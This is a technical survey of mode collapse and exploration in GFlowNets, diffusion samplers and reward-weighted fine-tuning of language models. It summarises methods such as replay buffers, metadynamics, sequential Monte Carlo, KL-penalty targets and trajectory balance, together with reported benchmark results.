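| Teacher or helper | a second sampler | building and scoring the second sampler's objects |
| Boosting | one sampler per stage | backward trajectories through every earlier sampler |
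| Mixture | one sampler per member and a classifier | synchronising the classifier across processes |

da Silva and colleagues measured up to four times the usual processing time per sample for the adaptive teacher, the sibling method, the method in *Avoid What You Know* and local search. Whether this matters depends on the reward. Suppose building and training on an object takes 10 milliseconds with the standard method and 40 with a helper. If the reward takes 1 millisecond, the helper makes each object 3.7 times as expensive. If the reward is a simulation that takes 10 seconds, the increase is only 0.3%, and a helper that saves even a few reward calls is worth having.

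Particle GFlowNets reduce the number of policy evaluations rather than reward calls, so they suit problems where the reward is quick to compute. When da Silva and colleagues made the reward slower by adding more data to a statistical model, the method's advantage shrank. They found that it converged in less running time than the adaptive teacher on two tasks, but the rewards in both were quick to compute.

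Communication between samplers slows each update of a mixture. With 64 samplers on one grid task, an update took 0.71 seconds for independent samplers, 0.98 for the plain mixture, 1.25 for data-parallel training and 1.48 for the exchange version. Much of the delay in the exchange version comes from the way the code sends trajectories, so a better implementation could be faster.

### Which missing modes each method can reach

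Replay can recover a mode that the sampler once produced and is now losing, if the buffer still contains an example. Local search can reach a mode a few changes away from a known object, if the objects in between have reasonable rewards. Particle GFlowNets make similar small moves, so they are best for exploring a large connected region quickly.

Thompson sampling can reach a more distant mode if at least one of its heads gives the path there enough probability. An error-guided helper doesn't need such a head, but it needs the main sampler's errors either to grow along that path or to follow a pattern from which the helper's network can predict where they are large.

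Boosting is a good choice when a sampler can reach a mode but most of its training goes to an easier one. Boosting removes the easier mode's reward, which pushes the next sampler towards other modes. A mixture is more useful when many modes are reachable and independent samplers would keep finding the same ones.

None of these methods reliably finds an isolated mode when neither the rewards nor the errors around it indicate where it is. The best option then is to get an example from another source, such as a database or a laboratory result, and train on backward trajectories from it.

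## Samplers for continuous targets built on diffusion

A diffusion sampler turns noise into a point in continuous space through many small steps, each of which adds a learned shift and fresh noise. Training aims to learn shifts that make the density of the final points proportional to the reward.

Suppose a one-dimensional target has two equal modes, at −6 and 6, and each is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The sampler starts at x = 0 and takes 100 steps, each lasting Δt = 0.01:

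next x = x + u(x, t) · Δt + σ · √Δt · z.

Here u is the learned push and z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. With σ = 6, the noise in each step has a standard deviation of 0.6. The final points from an untrained sampler with no push would have a standard deviation of 6, which is wide enough to reach both modes.

The correct push is toward the average of the end points that are still possible. A point at x = 2 after ten steps should end in the right-hand mode with probability 0.68, while a point at x = 5 after 90 steps is almost certain to end there. As with discrete objects, the early steps are correct only if they reflect how the reward divides between modes that are still distant.

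### The balance condition for a noisy path

Each step draws from a bell curve whose density we can compute, and multiplying these densities gives P_F(τ) for the whole path τ. The backward policy adds noise to a finished point until it returns to the start. The usual choice is a fixed rule, the Brownian bridge, which is random motion that has to begin at 0 and end at x. For a finished point at x = 6, the position halfway along has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3. Sendera, Kim and colleagues, in *Improved off-policy training of diffusion samplers* (2024), write the condition for a correct sampler as

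Ẑ · P_F(τ) = R(x) · P_B(τ | x).

This is trajectory balance with densities in place of probabilities. Trajectory balance and the log-variance loss can therefore both train diffusion samplers on paths from any source.

With a finite number of steps, the condition can hold only approximately. From a point midway between the modes with one step left, the sampler should jump to one mode or the other, but a single bell curve can't represent that choice. The mismatch disappears as the steps get smaller.

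### How this differs from an image model

We train an image generator by adding noise to real images and teaching a network to remove it. This is an ordinary prediction problem, and it amounts to minimising forward KL. If half the images show cats, half the training examples do too, whatever the generator currently produces.

When only the reward is available, there are no samples from the target to add noise to, so many diffusion samplers minimise reverse KL on their own output. The path integral sampler, for example, computes the gradient by differentiating through the whole simulation. Sendera and colleagues point out that this gradient is usually less noisy than that of on-policy trajectory balance, but the method can't use paths from other sources. Tamogashev and Whitammer (2025), in *Data-to-Energy Stochastic Dynamics*, warn that a sampler trained on-policy is very unlikely to explore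 modes it hasn't discovered. In the example, a sampler that had learned only the right-hand mode would finish left of zero about once in a billion paths.

### Collapse on a grid of spins

*Proximal Diffusion Neural Sampler* (Guo, Choi and colleagues, 2025) shows such a collapse on a discrete target, a 24 × 24 version of the earlier Ising model at low temperature, with its mostly-up and mostly-down modes. The "noise" here is a mask, so the sampler starts with every spin hidden and reveals them one at a time.

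The sampler was trained to minimise forward KL, which textbooks call mass covering, but estimating forward KL from the sampler's own output requires importance weights. The sampler quickly collapsed to one mode, and training on its own samples then reinforced that mode.

A rough calculation shows that the weights are very uneven at the start. The grid has about 1,100 neighbouring pairs, and each adds 0.6 to the log reward if its spins agree and subtracts 0.6 if they don't. Among random grids, the log reward has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √1,100, or about 20. In a batch of 1,000, the grid with the highest weight usually outweighs all the others together. If that grid has slightly more spins up than down, training raises the probability of up spins, and the next batch leans further towards up.

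### Moving towards the target in stages

Guo and colleagues replace the single hard problem with a series of easier ones. At each stage the sampler minimises

(reverse KL to the target) + (1/η) · (reverse KL to the previous sampler),

where both divergences compare whole paths and η is the step size. The exact solution is proportional to

(previous sampler)^(1/(1+η)) · (target)^(η/(1+η)).

The importance weights between one stage and the next are therefore the original weights raised to the power η/(1+η). With η = 1/19, the power is 0.05, and the standard deviation of the log weights at the first stage falls from about 20 to 1. A batch of 1,000 grids is then equivalent to about 370 equally weighted ones, so no single grid determines the direction of training.

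If every stage succeeds and the first sampler is uniform, stage k samples in proportion to R(x) raised to the power 1 − 0.95^k. The power reaches 0.40 after ten stages and 0.99 after ninety. The two modes begin to separate at stage 26, when the power is about 0.73. Until then, typical grids have patches of both directions, and the sampler can learn them without having to settle on one direction. When the modes separate, its output already includes both. Guo and colleagues also describe a rule that sets η automatically by limiting the distance to the next stage's target.

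The table gives their errors at the lower of two temperatures and includes LEAPS, an earlier learned sampler, and ordinary Metropolis–Hastings for comparison. The Potts model is a version with four spin states and therefore four modes. Magnetisation measures whether the modes are balanced, and correlation measures how strongly spins agree.

| Method | Ising magnetisation | Ising correlation | Potts magnetisation | Potts correlation |
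|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged sampler | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.0008 | 0.0006 |
| LEAPS | 0.030 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 0.002 | 0.0007 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

The staged sampler clearly avoids the collapse, though the older method was more accurate on the Ising model. LEAPS shows why both measures are needed. Completely random grids also have an average magnetisation of zero, so a small magnetisation error doesn't show that a sampler has found either mode.

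This approach works well when the modes are equal and mirror each other. But raising a reward to a power below 1 changes the balance between modes of different widths. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with Diffusion Paths* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) examines this problem in detail. One of its targets is an equal mixture of two bell curves in 20 dimensions, with variances of 0.5 and 0.2. At a power of 0.5, the narrow mode has about 1% of the wide mode's probability. A staged sampler that follows this route could lose the narrow mode early and would then have to find it again. Adding noise to samples from the target doesn't cause this distortion, because each mode keeps its share of the samples. But we can't compute the densities of the noised samples from the reward alone, so a network has to learn them.

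### A buffer improved by Langevin moves

Sendera and colleagues kept the target fixed and changed the training data. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Store finished points from the sampler in a replay buffer.
2. Improve them with Langevin moves, which combine a small step up the gradient of the log reward with random noise. A Metropolis–Hastings test accepts or rejects each move.
3. Add noise to the improved points with the backward policy, which produces complete training paths.
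4. Train on these paths with trajectory balance, alongside the sampler's own output.

The Langevin moves evaluate the reward and its gradient but not the sampler's network. Sendera and colleagues found that the recipe improved samples on various targets. Training on partial paths offered little benefit and required more computation.

Langevin moves climb to nearby peaks well but rarely cross to distant ones. In the two-mode example, a chain that moves about half a unit at a time has to pass through the middle to change modes. The half-unit strip around zero holds only 4.3 × 10^(−9) of the target's probability, so a correct chain is there for about one step in 235 million. Until the chain is halfway across, the gradient points back to the mode it is leaving.

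The recipe can still find both modes if the buffer starts with points on both sides. An untrained sampler with σ = 6 provides them, and Langevin moves then carry each point to the nearer mode. A buffer filled after the sampler has collapsed would contain points from only one mode, and Langevin moves would almost never carry them to the other.

Carter and colleagues adapted the recipe to discrete spaces, replacing Langevin moves with other kinds of MCMC. One of their targets is a mixture of 40 bell curves in four dimensions. They divided each coordinate into 256 values, written as eight bits, so each sample is 32 bits. The table gives the Sinkhorn distance, which is roughly how far the sampler's points must move to match true samples.

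| Method | Sinkhorn distance |
|---|---|
| Trajectory balance, on-policy | 2,143 |
| Trajectory balance with a buffer | 114 |
| Trajectory balance with a buffer and MCMC | 4.3 |
| VarGrad with a buffer and MCMC | 1,070 |
| MCMC alone | 4.9 |

On-policy training missed many of the modes, and of the samplers whose output Carter and colleagues plotted, only trajectory balance combined with a buffer and MCMC found all 40. MCMC alone did almost as well on average, but its results varied much more between runs. The encoding may explain why. They used a Gray code, in which neighbouring values differ by one bit, but flipping the leading bit sends a value to its mirror image on the other side of the range. A one-bit change can therefore be a long jump in the original space.

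A Potts model with three modes shows how much the MCMC moves can matter. At low temperature, trajectory balance had a magnetisation error of 0.96 on-policy and 0.95 with a buffer, so the buffer alone didn't prevent collapse. Adding MCMC reduced the error to 0.03. The moves came from the cluster-flipping Swendsen–Wang algorithm, which suits targets like this one, but most targets have no moves tailored to them.

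### Pushing the search out of visited regions

Metadynamics, a method from molecular simulation, deals with the barrier directly. It simulates a particle moving in an energy landscape where high reward means low energy, and at regular intervals it adds a small hill of energy at the particle's current position. The hills gradually fill the valley the particle is in until the particle crosses into the next one.

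In the two-mode example, the barrier is about 17 log-reward units high. If each hill is 0.1 units high with a standard deviation of 0.5, filling one valley takes roughly 1,150 hills. With a hill every ten steps, the particle would cross after about 11,500 steps, far sooner than a Langevin chain would.

*MetaGFN* (Phillips and Cipcigan, 2024) adapts this method to rewards whose gradient is unavailable. It estimates the landscape from the rewards at points the particle has already visited. It stores the particle's positions in a replay buffer, and the backward policy turns them into training paths.

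On a one-dimensional target with four components, three lie near the start and the fourth is a narrow peak at x = 20. Other exploration methods sometimes reproduced this peak, but only MetaGFN did so consistently. It kept supplying samples from the peak even when the sampler began to favour the other three components. Across five targets and three losses, MetaGFN had the lowest error in 12 of 15 comparisons.

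The most realistic test used alanine dipeptide, a small molecule whose main shapes depend on two angles. The table lists these shapes from most to least stable and shows how many of ten samplers trained with trajectory balance learned each one.

| Shape | On-policy | MetaGFN |
|---|---|---|
| P∥ | 10 | 8 |
| α_R | 10 | 9 |
| C5 | 10 | 8 |
| α′ | 5 | 9 |
| α_L | 0 | 8 |
| α_D | 0 | 0 |

MetaGFN found the rare α_L shape in eight runs, while on-policy training never did. One MetaGFN run failed to converge, which made MetaGFN's average error slightly worse than that of on-policy training. The improvement depended on the loss, as MetaGFN found α_L in one run with detailed balance and in none with subtrajectory balance.

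The method stores the hills on a grid, so it needs the important changes to be described by only a few coordinates. With 100 cells per coordinate, two coordinates need 10,000 cells and six need 10^12. For alanine dipeptide, chemists already knew the two angles, and long simulations had mapped the energy for every combination of them. The test therefore shows that metadynamics can guide a sampler once someone has identified the right coordinates, which may be hard for a new molecule.

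### Sequential Monte Carlo as a source of training data

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) runs many paths, called particles, at the same time. It gives each particle a weight, and now and then copies particles with high weights and drops those with low ones. Choi, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Sequential Monte Carlo for Amortised Sampling*, use the sampler itself to propose the steps. When a particle moves from s to s′, its weight is multiplied by

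F(s′) · P_B(s | s′) / ( F(s) · P_F(s′ | s) ),

where F is a learned state flow. Under detailed balance this ratio is always 1, so a perfect sampler needs no reweighting. When the sampler is imperfect, the surviving particles are closer to the target than its ordinary output. Choi and colleagues add noise to these particles with the backward policy and train on the resulting paths.

Suppose the sampler sends only one path in 1,000 to the left-hand mode. Of 2,000 particles, about two go left, and each gets about 1,000 times the weight of a particle on the right. After SMC resamples them, about half the particles are on the left. But in a batch of 100 particles, there is a 90% chance that none go left, and resampling can't then put any there.

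The weights also determine which stored points to replay, so this importance-weighted buffer favours points that are more likely under the target than they were under the sampler. If a few weights are too dominant, the method flattens the weights just enough to keep a minimum effective sample size. The table gives Sinkhorn distances on targets where the samplers couldn't use the gradient of the reward. The funnel target is very narrow at one end and wide at the other.

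| Training data | 40 modes, 2 dimensions | 40 modes, 5 dimensions | Funnel, 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 607 | 3,110 | 137 |
| On-policy and weighted buffer | 6.5 | 2,814 | 115 |
| With SMC | 40 | 331 | 139 |
| With SMC and weighted buffer | 6.5 | 83 | 116 |

The buffer was enough in two dimensions, but in five it helped little without SMC, probably because the sampler reached too few modes for the buffer to store. SMC made no useful difference on the funnel, which has no separate modes to find.

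The state flow also has to be learned. A common shortcut is to blend the starting distribution gradually into the reward. But a starting distribution centred on zero gives little weight to modes in the corners, so SMC tends to drop particles heading there. Training with these fixed blends was unstable on the 40-mode mixture in 50 dimensions, and adding a learned correction stabilised it.

### Reliance on gradients and on the starting distribution

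Many diffusion samplers include the gradient of the target inside the network. In the version that Sendera and colleagues tested, the push is

u(x, t) = a(x, t) + b(t) · ∇log R(x),

where the network learns both a and b. Even before a is accurate, the second term pulls points towards nearby peaks. Sendera and colleagues found that this helped off-policy training too, despite the extra computation. According to Chen and colleagues, recent studies suggest that success on targets with several modes often depends on it, and that without it the sampler can collapse severely.

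The sampler still needs the gradient after training, and one with 100 steps has to compute it 100 times for every sample. If each gradient requires a slow physical simulation, a learned sampler loses much of its advantage over MCMC.

Access to the gradient doesn't make exploration easy either. The samplers of Choi and colleagues could use the gradient on the 40-mode mixture in 50 dimensions, but on-policy trajectory balance still had a Sinkhorn distance of 3,904. Adding SMC alone made training unstable, and adding SMC with the weighted buffer reduced the distance only to 3,579. Guo and colleagues report 328 for their staged sampler on a mixture with the same name and dimension. The two papers give different scores for the same older method (6,883 and 5,435), so their results aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between 3,579 and 328 is large enough to suggest that approaching the target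 in stages helped.

The starting distribution matters for a similar reason. With σ = 1 instead of 6 in the two-mode example, an untrained sampler would land beyond 6 only about once in a billion paths. Increasing σ easily fixes this in one dimension but not in fifty. If the noise has a standard deviation of 6 in every direction, the chance of landing within one unit of the centre in all 50 coordinates is about 10^(−44).

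Chen and colleagues therefore search for the main modes first and build the starting distribution from Gaussians centred on them. Training then only has to correct the modes' shapes and relative weights. This is sensible when the search can find the modes, but it relies on that search, rather than on training, to discover them.

### Correcting the bias after training

A trained diffusion sampler is usually somewhat wrong, and we can't easily calculate the exact probability of a finished point, because infinitely many paths lead to it. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by correcting whole paths. From the current point x, their method adds noise step by step, then uses the trained sampler to remove it, which produces a new point y. Let τ_x be the noising path from x and τ_y the path that ends at y, both with the same noisy endpoint. For each path, let

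w(τ) = R(end point) · P_B(τ | end point) / P_F(τ | noisy endpoint).

The method moves to y with probability min(1, w(τ_y)/w(τ_x)) and otherwise stays at x. This is a Metropolis–Hastings test, and Z cancels from the ratio. If the sampler were perfect, w would be the same for both paths and the method would accept every move. Even if the network is inaccurate, the moves still leave the target distribution unchanged.

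The sampler's speed depends on how accurate the learned denoising paths are. With very small steps, the average acceptance rate is at least ½e^(−S), where S is the symmetric KL divergence between the learned and exact paths. This lower bound is 18% when S is 1 but only 0.3% when S is 5.

One test used 13 equally weighted modes in 20 dimensions. Over 100 runs, the total variation distance between the estimated and true mode weights averaged 0.21 for the trained sampler alone and 0.08 after correction. The best of the tempering methods, which move between flattened versions of the target, averaged 0.12. The uncorrected sampler found all 13 modes but gave the most common one about eight times the weight of the least common. Correction reduced that ratio to about 1.9.

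A second test used a statistical model of 272 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser. The model describes two groups of eruptions, and swapping the groups' labels leaves the probability unchanged, so there are two equal modes. The corrected sampler found both in all 100 runs, with an average ratio of 1.08 between their weights. The best tempering method found both in 94 runs, with an average ratio of 15.4.

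Correction works much less well when the sampler almost never proposes a mode. Suppose it proposes the left-hand mode once in 1,000 attempts, whatever the current point. Once the chain goes left, it rejects nearly every proposal to return and stays for about 1,000 iterations. Over a very long run, it spends half its time on each side, but after 10,000 iterations its estimate of the left-hand mode's share would still typically be off by about 0.16. If the sampler proposed that mode only once in a million attempts, a chain of 10,000 iterations that started on the right would have a 99% chance of never reaching it.

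## Language models trained towards a reward-weighted distribution

A language model has an advantage over a diffusion sampler because it can already write plausible text before reinforcement learning begins. Training then makes high-scoring responses, such as correct solutions to maths problems, more common. It also tends to reduce variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) summarises evidence that a single response is more likely to be right after training, but that the chance of at least one of many responses being right often falls, sometimes below that of the original model.

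A trained language model can repeat itself for two reasons. The target distribution may have little variety, so even a perfectly trained model would repeat itself. Or the target may be varied, but training misses part of it.

### The target that a KL penalty defines

Let r(y) be the score of a response y, q the model in training, and π_ref the reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The standard objective is to maximise

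(average of r(y) over responses from q) − β · KL(q‖π_ref).

The second term penalises the model for moving away from the reference. Here β is the weight of that penalty, and not the power to which we raised rewards earlier. Writing out the KL turns the objective into

Σ q(y) · [ r(y) − β log(q(y)/π_ref(y)) ] = β log Z − β · KL(q‖p), with p(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Only the last term depends on q, so maximising the objective is the same as minimising the reverse KL to p. The unnormalised reward R(y) from the earlier sections is now π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

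Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, which each score 1, while every other answer scores 0. The reference model gives A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.02.

| β | A | B | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.035 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.049 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.062 | 0.0001 |

A weaker penalty removes the wrong answers, but A stays 15 times as likely as B throughout.

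### When the target itself has little variety

GX-Chen and colleagues, in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trace much of the lost variety to this target. For any two responses,

log(p(y₁)/p(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

If the scores are equal, the last term is zero and β has no effect on the ratio. If the reference probabilities are equal, a small difference in score can make one response far more likely than the other. With β = 0.001, for example, a gap of 0.1 makes the better response e^100 (about 2.7 × 10^43) times as likely. This value is realistic. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *ARMOR* that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used it.

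When the responses differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which is more likely, and only a narrow range of β gives both substantial probability. If B scored 1.1 instead of 1, the two would be equally likely at β = 0.1/log 15, or about 0.037. A would be twice as likely as B at β = 0.05, and B would be ten times as likely as A at β = 0.02.

Penalising the forward KL instead has the same problem. The target becomes β · π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two responses with equal scores again keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference model.

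### Correcting the scores

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the scores so that the target is varied. They set a threshold for a good response and choose an anchor z, the good response with the highest reference probability. Every good response y then gets the score

r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

The extra term cancels the reference model's preference. In the example, A is the anchor and B gets a bonus of β · log 15. This raises B's score to 1.27 when β = 0.1 and to only 1.0027 when β = 0.001, but both bonuses make A and B equally likely in the target.

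This target gives every good response the same probability, so the probabilities are no longer proportional to the original reward. If a thousand odd texts pass the threshold along with one natural one, the natural one gets about a thousandth of the probability on good responses. The method therefore needs a score that rejects odd texts.

In the simplest experiment, a language model with 3 billion parameters had to write either 1 or 2, and both were correct. With ordinary scores, all but one run ended up producing a single answer. With the corrected scores, many runs produced both about equally often. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which was more likely under the original model, so presumably a few settled on 2. The target can't explain those few, because it never gives the higher probability to the originally less likely of two equally good answers. Training must also have contributed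 to the collapse.

The gains were smaller on realistic tasks. On creative questions, a judge counted an average of 4.62 distinct kinds of response from the best corrected version, 4.01 from the untrained model and 3.96 from GRPO, a common training algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. The standard errors were about 0.25. Training with either method lowered a measure of variety in meaning from 0.220 to 0.193. On two drug-design tasks, the correction raised the number of different molecules above the lower score threshold by about 4%, from 6,569 to 6,834 on one and from 5,433 to 5,635 on the other.

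### A popular answer gets larger updates

Sinha, Elango and Liu blame the maximisation of expected score itself, in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. Let p_i be the current probability of outcome i, and let a_i be its score minus the average score. If each outcome has its own adjustable weight in a softmax, and training follows the exact gradient without a KL penalty, then

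d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j.

The more common of two equally good answers therefore gets the larger update. In the example, A and B are both 0.68 above the average score at the start. A's term is 0.3 × 0.68 = 0.204 and B's is 0.02 × 0.68 = 0.014, so A pulls ahead. Treating all the wrong answers as a single outcome, we can solve the equations exactly:

| Share of wrong answers | A is more likely than B by a factor of |
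|---|---|
| 68% (start) | 15 |
| 10% | 62 |
| 1% | 200 |
| 0.1% | 640 |

With a KL penalty, the best possible ratio is still 15, so this is a failure of the second kind. The penalty pulls the ratio back towards 15, but at β = 0.001 it is so weak that a run can end long before it takes effect.

Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's score by the current probability of that outcome. Without a KL penalty, training then settles where probability is proportional to score, so A and B would each have probability one half. They estimate an outcome's probability from its frequency in the group of responses to the same prompt. If A appears seven times in a group of eight and B once, A's score becomes 8/7 and B's becomes 8. But this only raises B's score when B appears in the group, and at the start only 15% of groups of eight would include it.

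The method also needs a rule for when two responses count as the same outcome. If the rule compares only the final answers to a maths problem, all correct solutions count as the same and the scaling can't encourage different ways of reasoning. If it compares the full text, nearly every response is unique and the scaling does nothing.

On a two-dimensional grid with four equal modes, scaling reduced GRPO's error by a factor of nine, and the sampler recovered all four modes. On a four-dimensional grid, the error fell by only about 30%. *FlowRL*, which trains with a form of trajectory balance, collapsed onto one mode in two dimensions, as GRPO did without scaling. The four modes have equal rewards, so the loss of the other three can't be due to a target based on those rewards.

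### A varied target that the model can't follow

Dymetman studied scores that are either 0 or 1. As β approaches zero, the target approaches the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong responses removed. In the example, the filtered model gives A with probability 0.9375 and B with probability 0.0625.

The β needed for a given accuracy follows from the formula for p. If the reference model is right with probability a, the target is right with probability μ when

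1/β = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − a)/a).

If the reference model is right 10% of the time, the target is right 90% of the time at β = 0.23 and 99.9% of the time at β = 0.11. Reducing β further to 0.001 barely changes the target but can greatly affect training. A gain of 0.05 in accuracy counts as much in the objective as a reduction of 0.05/β in the KL from the reference model. That reduction is 0.5 at β = 0.1 and 50 at β = 0.001, so a small gain in accuracy can outweigh a very large loss of variety.

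This matters when the model can't represent the target, as with the earlier sampler that had to give two objects the same probability. Dymetman's test used sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence was correct if its first and last tokens matched. The model chose the last token based only on the middle one, so it couldn't copy the first token directly. It could still be correct every time by always generating 000.

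| β | Most common sequences after training |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 000 (99.6%) |

With a weak penalty, the total variation distance from the filtered model was about 0.67, although the same kind of model could get within about 0.37. Sampling noise did not cause this gap, because Dymetman calculated every gradient exactly.

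A model that conditioned on both earlier tokens, and so could represent the target, also collapsed when training started from the reference model with a weak penalty. Starting instead from a solution for a moderate penalty greatly reduced the collapse. The staged diffusion sampler uses a similar approach.

Dymetman suggests minimising the forward KL from the filtered model instead, which favours models that cover all the correct responses. This requires samples from the filtered model, or a good approximation to them. We can get exact samples by generating responses from the reference model and keeping the correct ones. This takes about three attempts per sample in the A and B example, but about a million if the reference model is right once in a million attempts.

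### When the code optimises a different objective

All of this assumes that the program minimises the reverse KL to p. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, showed that many don't. Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so programs estimate the penalty from samples. A correct estimate can still have the wrong gradient.

The simplest estimate of the KL penalty is log q(y) − log π_ref(y), where y is sampled from the model q. Differentiating this estimate as part of the loss gives ∇log q(y), which averages to zero over the model's samples, so the penalty adds only noise to the gradient. Subtracting the estimate from the reward instead, and treating it as a constant during differentiation, gives the correct gradient.

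GRPO usually puts a different estimate in the loss, and the gradient of that estimate is also biased. Training with this estimate was stable in Shah and colleagues' experiments, but it doesn't optimise the intended objective. Across two models, methods with unbiased gradients performed better on new maths problems similar to the training ones and on questions from science subjects that the training didn't cover.

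### Learning from stale responses

A language model generates a response one token at a time, but it can process a finished response in a single pass during training. If the same machines do both jobs, training has to wait for generation. Asynchronous systems avoid this wait by generating responses continuously on some machines while training on others. The responses then come from an older copy of the model, so training is off-policy.

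Importance weights become unreliable for long responses. Suppose the log ratio between the current and older model varies independently at each token, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The mean squared weight is then e^0.9, or about 2.5, for a response of 1,000 tokens, and e^9, or about 8,100, for one of 10,000 tokens. At the longer length, about 8,100 responses from the older model are only as informative as one from the current model. Huang, Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern in practice in *Stable Asynchrony*. A small fraction of stale samples dominated the updates and made training less stable than on-policy training.

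A balance loss needs no such weights. Each response has only one trajectory, so trajectory balance becomes

( log Ẑ + log q(y) − log π_ref(y) − r(y)/β )².

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) identifies the loss used for the Kimi language models as a close relative of this one. The Kimi loss replaces log Ẑ with the average score divided by β, which avoids estimating Z. In the example with β = 0.1, the reference model's responses have an average score of 0.32, so the replacement is 3.2, whereas log Z is 8.9.

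The gap doesn't change the average gradient when we train on the model's own output, for the reason given earlier for errors in Ẑ, but it does when we train on other data. If we minimise the Kimi loss exactly on responses from the reference model, wrong answers keep 2.6% of the probability instead of 0.01%. The model stays closer to the reference than the stated β implies. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) describes this kind of effect as implicit regularisation.

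One can also repeat the update, using the latest model as the reference each time. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses the ideal case, in which every round reaches its exact target. Each round multiplies the probabilities by a factor of e^(r/β) and rescales them to sum to one, so ten rounds with β = 1 have the same target as one round with β = 0.1. As the number of rounds grows, the model approaches a distribution over only the highest-scoring responses, with their original probabilities relative to one another.

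### Trajectory balance with many generators

Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025) built a system around this idea in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*. Several machines generate responses and store them in a shared buffer, while another trains the model on them with the VarGrad version of the loss. To make the updates less noisy, the system typically used 20 responses per prompt, compared with about four in similar methods.

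On school maths problems, with equal hardware, the system trained nearly 50 times faster than VinePPO, the only other method with comparable accuracy. It trained 1.5 times faster than an asynchronous method designed for speed, and its accuracy was 1.8% higher. When summarising online posts, it was about five times faster than the asynchronous method. Its summaries were about as good as those from on-policy training, winning 86% of comparisons, against 86% for PPO and 85% for online DPO, the best-known alternative.

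A third task was to write varied prompts that provoke harmful responses from another model. The comparison did not use equal hardware. With GPT-2, the system took 1.7 hours on four processors and the earlier method took 11.9 hours on one, so total processor time fell from 11.9 hours to 6.8. But variety, measured as the average distance between prompts, also fell, from 0.65 to 0.42. Using 64 processors raised it only to 0.49 and took 186 processor-hours. With a larger model, variety rose slightly, from 0.32 to 0.35, and total processor time rose from 37 to 46 hours.

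The system did best when it used plenty of recent data. Bartoldson and colleagues varied the share of prompts for which training used the newest responses, and drew responses for the other prompts from the whole buffer. The summaries won 67% of comparisons with a share of 0.4, 82% with 0.5 and 80% with 0.6. Three settings on one task aren't much evidence, but Bartoldson and colleagues also conclude that on-policy updates are generally the most effective. The later conference version of *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* extends the tests to a 7-billion-parameter model and reports high accuracy even as the data become more stale.

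### What FlowRL changes

*FlowRL* applies trajectory balance to long chains of reasoning, with a small network that learns log Z for each question. It also divides the log probabilities by the length of the response and weights each response by a clipped importance ratio, which keeps the training stable.

The first addition changes the target. At zero loss, the ratio q(y)/π_ref(y) is now e^(c · length), where c depends on the question and the score. Relative to the reference model, if a correct solution of 1,000 tokens becomes twice as likely, an equally good solution of 2,000 tokens to the same question becomes four times as likely. Scores also change during training because *FlowRL* measures each one relative to its group. A correct answer has a rescaled score of 2.6 if it is the only correct one among eight, but 1.0 if half are correct.

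The method still did well on maths benchmarks. With 32 billion parameters, it averaged 48.4% accuracy, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO, although PPO did better on two of the six benchmarks. With 7 billion parameters, its lead was smaller, at 35.6% against 32.5% for GRPO. A language model judge gave its solutions nearly twice the variety score of the best alternative.

Without the importance weights, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell to 26.7%, well below GRPO's. The guarantee that trajectory balance needs no such weights applies only at zero loss, which a language model trained on a few responses per question never reaches. The experiments measured accuracy and variety, so they don't show how close the model came to its target distribution.

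### Collapse at the first few tokens

In *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training*, Wang, Lu and Wang (2026) found two patterns in models trained with trajectory balance. In prefix collapse, many responses share the same opening and differ only towards the end. In length bias, responses are systematically too short or too long.

Prefix collapse starts because a few high-scoring responses dominate the updates. Training on each one makes its opening more likely, so the next batch contains more texts with that opening. Replay can make this worse, because a buffer that favours high rewards fills up with near copies of the same responses.

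In their clearest test, the model had to write arithmetic expressions equal to 24. There are about 6,400 correct expressions, so they could count how many of them the model produced. They compared trajectory balance with their own loss, RapTB, using three kinds of buffer.

| Replay buffer | Trajectory balance | RapTB |
|---|---|---|
| Favours high rewards | 5 | 247 |
| Favours reward, variety and a range of lengths | 642 | 1,337 |
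| Drawn from the full list of correct expressions | 5,198 | 5,221 |

More than 90% of the model's expressions were correct in every case. With the same loss, changing the data raised the number of different solutions from 5 to 5,198. So the model could represent the varied target, and trajectory balance could teach it once the data covered the solutions. Nobody has the full list of solutions on a real problem, but the middle row shows that choosing better from what the model itself finds helps a lot.

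RapTB keeps the ordinary trajectory balance loss and adds a second term for each prefix of a response. The credit a prefix gets is a blend of the best score reached at any later point in the same response and a smoothed average of the later scores. For example, "6 ×" is worthless by itself but gets credit if the model goes on to write "6 × 4". Because this credit isn't the true reward, the extra term shifts the ideal solution slightly, and giving the term less weight makes the shift smaller.

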